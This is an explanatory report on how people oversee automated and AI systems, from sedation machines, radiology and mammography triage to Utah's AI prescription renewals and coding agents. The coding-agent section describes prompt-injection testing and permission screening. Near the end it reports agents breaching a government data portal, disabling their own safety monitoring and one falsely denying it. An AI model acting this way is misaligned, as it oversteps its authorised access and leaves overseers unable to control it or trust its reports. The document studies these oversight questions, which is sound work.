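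Lin blames financial incentives. Insurers often paid for anesthesia separately, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, covered it for screening colonoscopies with no deductible. Many endoscopy practices earned a large part of their income from these charges. Tobe, who publishes a robotics newsletter, put the cost of Sedasys at about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist. But the practice buying Sedasys would not necessarily receive the savings. Suppose a practice performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year and an insurer pays $600 for anesthesia each time. Switching to Sedasys would save the insurer $3 million a year and cost the practice $750,000, plus any anesthesia income it lost.

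Faster recovery would recoup only part of this. Virginia Mason saved a little over $14,000 a month on recovery-room staffing, or about $170,000 a year. At $150 each, its roughly 3,600 procedures would have cost $540,000.

Lin had advised the company and so had a reason to blame payment rules instead of the product, while Mahmoud and Mason belong to the profession that Sedasys threatened. Evidence from other countries favors Lin's explanation. Nurses commonly give propofol in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, while anesthesiologists usually give it in France, where they charge separate fees. American nurses rarely give it even without a machine, so the design of Sedasys cannot be the main obstacle. The drug's label and legal risks also discourage them, so payment is not the only cause.

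The on-site rule made the financial problem worse. A hospital usually has an anesthesiologist in the building, but a small endoscopy center might have had to pay for both an anesthesiologist and the machine. The company's restructuring explains the timing of the withdrawal better than weak sales do. Shortly before the withdrawal, Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business and said it wanted to focus on products with high growth (Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). Still, it would have had little reason to drop a machine that was selling well.

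### Automated anesthesia after Sedasys

Other forms of automation were already more common. In target-controlled infusion, an anesthesia provider chooses a drug concentration, and a computer adjusts the pump to reach it, using a model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. By 2018 this was routine in many countries, though not in the United States, according to Mahmoud and Mason. Target-controlled infusion helps anesthesia providers do their work, so it threatens their jobs less than Sedasys did. Researchers have also tested closed-loop systems, which measure the patient's response and raise or lower the dose. One experimental system, the iControl-RP, monitors brain waves, and its developers had tested it on children by 2015.

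Some hospitals have replaced the anesthesiologist with a nurse instead of a machine. *The stepwise implementation of a safe and effective Endoscopist-Directed Nurse-Administered Propofol Sedation* (Godambe, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes training nurses to give propofol for low-risk colonoscopies in Queensland, Australia, where endoscopy relies heavily on specialist anesthetists. When Virginia Mason lost Sedasys, it kept the machine's dosing rules and had nurses apply them with ordinary infusion pumps. By 2017 it had treated more than 5,000 patients this way without a serious complication. Lin reports that most of its doctors and nurses found the pumps easier to use than Sedasys.

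## Doctors using AI advice, and the second reader in breast screening

Sedasys controlled the drug itself, but most medical AI only advises a doctor, for example by estimating the probability that an X-ray shows disease. In experiments, doctors have relied on such advice both too little and too much. Radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them, while doctors in another trial made worse diagnoses when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

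Both mistakes weaken the case for having a doctor check the AI's advice on every patient, because doctors who discount good advice lose much of its benefit and doctors who accept bad advice add little protection. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI instead sorted the mammograms (breast X-rays) into those that needed two radiologists and those that needed only one, so most women's scans were read by one radiologist instead of two.

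### How radiologists weighed AI predictions

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023 working paper, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists read old chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

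The researchers had each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, and with both. One group read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget their earlier answers.

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. A radiologist who correctly saw something that most of the five missed would be marked wrong.

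One measure of accuracy is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AI scored 0.85 on this measure, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have given a score of 0.88.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists also took slightly longer with the predictions. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

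To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model uses odds, meaning the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A person who combines the evidence correctly gives both sources full weight, so *b* and *d* both equal 1. The radiologists gave nearly full weight to their own evidence (*d* = 0.87) but only about a quarter of full weight to the AI's (*b* = 0.26).

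Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20 percent chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. The AI then supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by ten, to 2.5, which is a probability of 71 percent. With the estimated weights, and leaving out a constant in the model, the radiologist would report only about 35 percent.

The AI's advice sometimes did harm because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. An AI prediction of 40 percent may be well above the usual rate of a disease, so on its own it is a reason for suspicion. But a radiologist who has already noticed a shadow on the image may have reason to become less suspicious on learning that the prediction is only 40 percent. When the AI's predictions were between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while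 correct reasoning would have lowered them. Their other mistake, giving the AI too little weight, can't explain the harm, because an estimate that moves too little in the right direction still improves.

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel out when weighted by how common they are. The researchers' theory predicted that the AI would help in about 25 percent of readings, and in those the radiologists' error fell by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 54 percent the theory made no clear prediction, and the error rose by 0.033. In the remaining 22 percent it predicted harm, and the error rose by 0.043.

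The radiologists mostly approved of the AI but made little use of it, a problem their stated opinions would not have revealed. Only 16 percent thought it was inaccurate, and only 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Opinion and use also differed among the rail signalers, who were lukewarm about a system they relied on all day.

### Dividing cases between doctors and AI

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. They also used the radiologists' own follow-up decisions, which implied that a missed abnormality was about twice as bad as a false alarm.

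The best division of work between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a miss. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save about $5 per patient compared with a radiologist reading everything alone.

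Hospitals usually show the AI's advice to a doctor who makes every decision. The calculation is a serious argument against this arrangement only if doctors keep making the same mistakes. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist using AI. The participants studied fifty examples of the AI's predictions before they started, and the experiment did not test whether longer training or experience would help.

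The calculation also depends on which AI is used. Radiologists were useful partly because they could read the patient's history, which CheXpert could not. A newer system that used both the history and the image might leave radiologists fewer cases. It might also be wrong in less predictable ways than a program that gives one probability for each disease.

### Doctors given wrong ChatGPT suggestions

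In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult ordinary medical sources and suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients.

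| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 22 | 22 |
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The results come from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

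These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half the suggestions in the second group were right. If the wrong suggestions did not affect the other three cases, the share of correct leading diagnoses in the cases with errors fell by about 29 percentage points, from about 91 to 62 percent. Most doctors still got those cases right, but the 20 hours of training clearly did not fully protect them from wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

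Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. They have a good point, because no one in the trial received the same errors attributed to a colleague or a textbook, and in the cadet experiment, human and AI advice changed people's answers about equally often.

A more fundamental problem with calling the result over-reliance is that the doctors also had no reason to expect half of the suggestions to be wrong. Even someone who gave ChatGPT exactly the weight its normal accuracy deserved would do worse when researchers secretly made it less accurate. To show that doctors trust such advice too much, a trial would have to compare the weight they gave it with the weight it deserved, as the radiology experiment did.

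The trial also cannot show whether doctors would do better without ChatGPT, because all of them had access to it. If they would have reached the right leading diagnosis in 80 percent of cases on their own, then by the estimates above, access to ChatGPT would help as long as fewer than about 36 percent of its suggestions were wrong. That threshold would matter more to a hospital than the result when half the suggestions are wrong.

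The two experiments can both be right, because a doctor may give AI too little weight on average and still follow its advice in a particular case where it is wrong. The format of the advice probably matters too. CheXpert gave radiologists a number to compare with an image they had years of practice reading, whereas ChatGPT gave general reasons that could sound convincing even when wrong.

### What doctors say about AI

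The American Medical Association (AMA) found in its 2026 survey that 81 percent of doctors used AI in their work, up from 38 percent in 2023. More than three-quarters thought AI improved their ability to care for patients, compared with 65 percent in 2023. The ASCO Post reports that 1,692 doctors responded between January 15 and February 2. The margin of error for a sample that size is only two or three points, but participation was voluntary, and doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

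Doctors most commonly used AI to summarize medical research and write up patient care, and the average doctor had only 2.3 uses, so the rise in use does not mean that most doctors let AI influence a diagnosis. A radiologist who sees AI marks on every scan and a psychiatrist who uses AI only to draft notes would both count as users, so an overall figure for the profession could hide large differences between specialties.

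Eighty-eight percent of doctors were also concerned about losing skills, especially those with ten years or less in practice. Airline pilots have reported the same worry for decades. Forty percent of doctors said they were equally excited and concerned about AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, nearly half of doctors strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret their own radiology or pathology results without a doctor.

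| What doctors wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence of safety and effectiveness | 88% |
| Data privacy | 86% |
| To be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI | 85% |

Doctors ranked clear rules on liability as the most important regulation for building trust. This is partly self-protection, since a doctor who follows wrong advice may be sued. But liability also affects how sensible doctors use the advice, because if overriding a correct AI and following a wrong one carry different legal risks, they will lean toward the legally safer choice whatever they think of the AI's accuracy.

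### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, because one may notice what the other misses. Even so, some cancers are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. These interval cancers are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Estimates suggest that radiologists could have seen 20 to 30 percent of them on the previous scan, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

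Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. The new workflow had three steps:

1. The AI analyzed the scan and estimated the risk of cancer.
2. It sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two.
3. It highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, who decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

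In the interim results, the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings. Reading every scan twice would take 200 readings per 100 women, so the AI group needed about 112. If every scan had either one reader or two, about 88 percent had only one.

For those women, no human did the second reading, but a radiologist still read every scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

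| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers that were large | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

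### What the mammography results establish

The trial gives strong evidence that the new workflow is not much worse than two radiologists. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the workflow if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20 percent higher. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with an uncertainty range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the result met the test, though the upper end of the range was close to the limit.

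The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the press release about it said it did. A difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance. The lower numbers of invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group over the whole period, at screening or afterwards, when random assignment should give both groups about the same number. Some of these were probably slow-growing cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

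Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. Adding 65 cancers found at screening to the standard group's results would raise its sensitivity from 73.8 to 77.9 percent, which is more than half of the difference between the groups. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. This is reassuring, because in-situ cancers are more likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were simply found early.

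A radiologist who knows that the AI has rated a scan low-risk might look at it less carefully. This would be an omission error, like those Skitka's students made. The results suggest that such errors did little harm overall, but the radiologists in this trial were moderately to highly experienced. A screening program that left a beginner as the only reader might do worse. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

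Showing AI predictions to radiologists did not improve their average accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment, but cancer detection was higher with AI in the Swedish trial. The two studies used different tasks and software, and the Swedish AI also decided how many people looked at each scan. Because the trial introduced this sorting and the highlighting together, it cannot show which of them increased detection.

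### Why radiologists accepted a single reader

Radiologists' workload is one likely reason. Gommers told ecancer that AI could ease the "substantial pressure" on radiologists and free them for other clinical work. Where a screening program is short of radiologists, fewer readings shorten queues rather than cut jobs. Sedasys, by contrast, threatened to move work and income from one specialty to another.

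Keeping one reader probably mattered as well. Gommers stressed that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. Radiologists kept control of the diagnosis and gave up only repeat readings. Unlike a lone pilot, a radiologist who falls ill can leave the work to someone else.

Radiologists could also test the change safely on a large scale before committing to it. A screening program can compare two workflows in a hundred thousand women and count the missed cancers two years later. Such evidence is much harder to collect about flying with one pilot.

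The trial did not measure how willing radiologists were to give up the second reading, so these explanations rest on how the workflow operated and what the researchers said about it. Radiologists' response to plans to let AI clear low-risk scans without any radiologist would help distinguish between the explanations. The staff shortage would be the same, and good trial evidence might be available. If radiologists still opposed the plans, giving up the second reading had probably been acceptable to them because one reader remained.

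Some screening programs adopted AI before the Swedish trial published its final results. The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI to send low-risk scans to a single radiologist in November 2021, while the trial was still recruiting women. In 2023, Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm replaced one of its two readers with AI. The final results cannot explain these early decisions, and workload was probably a bigger factor. In January 2026, Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, still described wide use in screening programs as a future prospect. She wanted data on later screening rounds and costs, and continuous monitoring wherever programs introduced AI.

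### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and allowed Doctronic, a New York startup, to renew prescriptions by AI without a doctor's approval. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, and the program began in December 2025.

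Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that it covered 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. Painkillers, injected drugs and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were among the exclusions. A human doctor must write the first prescription, and the AI cannot change the treatment. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, describes how a renewal works:

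1. The patient confirms their identity on Doctronic's website.
2. A chatbot asks about the patient's prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription.
3. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription and sends it to a pharmacy.
4. If the request needs more attention, it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the system runs at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, although Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Utah had permitted the AI to prescribe without human oversight, as early descriptions said, but it was not yet doing so.

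*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists a review of the first 250 patients among the program's safeguards. That sample could reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83. That would be far too many for a service meant to handle large numbers of routine requests.

Doctronic's published evidence was about diagnosing new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. Its scientists had compared the AI's diagnoses with those of human doctors in 500 online consultations and found that they matched 80 percent of the time. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch.

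Early in the program, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, according to News From The States. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said that Doctronic was too cautious and often sent uncontroversial requests to doctors. Excess caution is the safer error, but it reduces the savings the program is supposed to bring.

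### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board had no say in the decision. Its head, Alan Smith, told Perrone that members learned of the program from the news. In March 2026, 11 of them asked the state to stop it. The program's own oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the state replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the licensing board to discuss Doctronic's monthly reports.

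Smith objected that the list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that Michelle McOmber, who heads the Utah Medical Association, asked how the AI would know that a doctor had meant a prescription only as a temporary trial. A chatbot could ask about both, but it might not get a complete answer from a patient who doesn't know which details matter.

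Lapsed prescriptions can also harm patients. State officials said the program could prevent lapses and help rural areas with few doctors, according to Fortune (2026). A busy doctor may approve a renewal without asking the patient anything, in which case the AI could be more careful. To find out whether AI renewals are safer, Utah would need to compare them with ordinary renewals for similar patients, counting both dangerous renewals and missed doses.

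The board failed to stop the program, but the state removed several drugs from the list in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that the program has also grown, with pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on by October.

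### How medical associations responded

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed any move to autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence showed that they were safe and effective. Its president and its governor for Utah, Carney and Tipton, stated this position in a letter to the licensing board. They also wanted appropriate physician oversight, which could rule out full automation whatever the evidence showed.

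The AMA's position became more detailed during 2026. Its chief executive, John Whyte, initially warned that clinical decisions made without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that in June, delegates told the association to seek laws requiring autonomous tools, including those that prescribe, to work at the direction of the treating physician. Doctronic's fully automated phase would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

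In October the AMA published a framework that requires evidence before AI is given clinical authority (Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). A month later, it adopted a policy against licensing AI as physicians (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). The two positions are compatible if AI can be authorized to do particular tasks but never licensed as a doctor. A safety trial could settle whether an AI renews prescriptions safely, but not whether it should count as a physician.

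Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, blamed doctors' resistance to AI prescribing on economic interests and worries about jobs. That may be part of the reason, but renewing prescriptions is a minor chore for most doctors, and Utah's stated aim was to relieve them of it. The larger threat is to doctors' control over medical work. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, expects AI to take over many other routine tasks, such as ordering tests and analyzing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

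The AMA can lobby for its policies but cannot impose them on state governments. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a Cicero Institute template. The FDA said in July that it had not authorized any AI chatbot, but has indicated it will take a hands-off approach.

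## Software engineers approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs it and corrects it until a task is done. Software engineers can often choose to let an agent act without their approval by changing a setting, whereas Utah's medical board had no say when the state let an AI renew prescriptions. Many engineers let agents act without approval, although few say they trust AI with important decisions at work. This is most likely because mistakes in software are usually easy to undo, and approving every command takes time but stops few dangerous ones.

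### Where a person can stand

A coding agent works in a loop:

1. The engineer describes a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. A language model reads the relevant files and proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command on the computer.
3. Depending on the settings, the action runs at once or waits for the engineer's approval.
4. The model receives the result and proposes the next action.
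5. When the work is finished, the agent presents its changes, often as a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the shared code. Automated tests run, and another engineer may read the changes.

| The engineer's role | What it saves | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each command | Nothing | Harmful commands that the engineer approves without reading |
| Lets a program screen commands | Most interruptions | Harmful commands that the program misses |
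| Reviews only the finished changes | Time spent watching the agent | Damage during the work, such as deleted or leaked data |
| Sees only test results | Time spent reading code | Faults that the tests don't cover |

The first arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the others are level 7 or higher. An engineer who reviews the work only after the agent finishes can reject bad code but cannot take back a file the agent has already published.

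Approving each command becomes impractical as agents do more. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes this oversight as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. Reviewing finished work has a similar problem. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, according to figures that Kwa (2026) cites. If they still spent the same time per day on review, each line would get an eighth as much.

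### Trust and use in developer surveys

More than 30,000 people in 169 countries responded to the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83 percent used at least one AI tool at work. About 14,300 people said how much they trusted the output.

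| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust to get 87 percent, and calls this a huge increase from 31 percent in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. An engineer who checks every line could choose the most popular answer in 2026 and count as trusting AI. Stack Overflow (2025) had announced that trust was at an all-time low. Trust may have risen since then, but these figures can't show by how much.

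For nearly half of the respondents, trust depended on how easily they could check the work. Similarly, the engineers who assessed Auto-GCAS said that test results determined their final trust.

Developers also limit where they use AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) likewise reports that manual checks still control what reaches production.

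*How are developers using AI?* (Google, 2025) reports results from DORA, Google's annual survey of how organizations build and release software. In the 2025 edition, 24 percent of respondents trusted AI a lot or a great deal, and 30 percent trusted it a little or not at all. Google counts 65 percent as relying on AI heavily, but that includes 37 percent who reported only a "moderate amount" of reliance. The other 28 percent relied on it a lot or a great deal, which is close to the share who trusted it that much. TechTarget (2025) reports that the share with little or no trust had fallen from 39 percent in 2024, while use of AI rose from 76 to 90 percent.

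Trust seems to vary with experience, though the evidence is thin. In a smaller survey in March 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) found that experienced developers still went to technical documentation first, while those in early or mid-career might start with AI. Among weekly AI users, 47 percent said that lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38 percent of daily users. Familiarity may build trust, or people who distrust AI may use it less.

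Stack Overflow's respondents are also not a random sample. The company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Developers who stopped visiting the site because AI now answers their questions are less likely to see the survey, so it may understate trust.

### How often engineers let agents act alone

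Anthropic's Claude Code, one of the most widely used coding agents, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other software built on the company's models. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rose with experience, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Experienced users did not interrupt the agent much more often than new ones.

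Experienced users therefore approve fewer individual actions, and their additional interruptions make up for only a little of the difference. Anthropic describes the gradual change as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just have changed a default that never suited them. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

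The study concluded that users give agents less freedom than the models can handle. It cited an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent with that failure rate still needs someone to check its work, and the estimate does not measure how much damage the agent might do when it fails.

By the summer, many users had stopped approving commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

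Users who still saw permission prompts approved 97 percent of them. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many click through without reading, and notes that the same users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if 97 percent of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve about that many. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

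### Testing human approval

Anthropic also ran an experiment on how well people review commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, a setting in which a separate program screens each action and blocks risky ones. The figures in the table are calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

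| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89 percent. Having the testers review everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the total only to 89.6 percent. Their attention also declined. They stopped about 17 percent of commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Hawley had warned of the same problem with Patriot crews.

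The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers might read commands more carefully on their own projects. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study. But the gap is so large that engineers could be several times as careful as the testers and still do worse than auto mode.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These percentages don't account for how often sessions in each setting were flagged. If the safety system had flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, the two settings would have been equally harmful overall. Users may also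 have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the screening program. The program's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, fewer than one in a thousand worked even with permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

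Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that constantly approving actions leads to "confirmation fatigue". But Willison (2026) pointed out that auto mode would still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage from commands that both people and screening programs miss.

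On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. A person resumes approving actions if the program blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Estimated and actual speed

Engineers have badly misjudged how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (uncertainty range 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed it had made them roughly 20 percent faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points (METR 2026).

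The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who liked AI most were reluctant to take part.

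Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Still, their reluctance is clearer evidence of reliance than most survey answers, since they were turning down paid work.

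The developers may be right that they are faster now, but their estimates remain doubtful. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked about value, respondents typically said AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. They also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial found a slowdown. Both results could be correct, because the survey respondents were not the trial participants and were estimating value rather than time.

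METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates. Seven respondents claimed especially large gains. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

These studies measured speed, not whether developers noticed dangerous actions. But an engineer who overestimates the time an agent saves will also overestimate the time lost to approving its actions, and may be too quick to stop approving them.

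### OpenAI's agent incidents

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

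On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These cases reveal a weakness in reviewing only finished work, though they don't show how often agents misbehave, because they don't include a count of the tasks that went well. A reviewer of finished work relies on the agent's account of what it did and on records of its actions, and an agent that weakens monitoring and then denies it can make both unreliable. Requiring approval for each command might have exposed the problem earlier, but Anthropic's testers usually approved dangerous commands even when the commands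 were in plain view.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), this training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though an agent can delete or send a lot of data in that time.

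In these reviews, people approve a model's wider use rather than each command. The reviews apply inside OpenAI and don't determine how its customers supervise coding agents. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in late October, after OpenAI's disclosures, that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

### Why engineers give up approval

Most mistakes by a coding agent do little harm because engineers can restore an earlier version of the code in minutes, and automated tests catch many faults soon after the agent makes them. Doctors and pilots rarely have either safeguard.

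Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, each answer takes five seconds, and one command in 20,000 is dangerous. In 100 working days, the engineer would spend about 28 hours on approvals and see one dangerous command. An engineer who caught 13.6 percent of such commands, as the testers did, would spend about 200 hours for each one stopped. That would be a waste if the damage took an afternoon to repair, but worthwhile if the command would erase a customer database.

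Employers also reward speed. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it produce about 25 percent more pull requests. The figure does not come from a randomized trial and does not measure the value of the changes. A person quoted by TechTarget described constant pressure to move faster, with stability coming "second".

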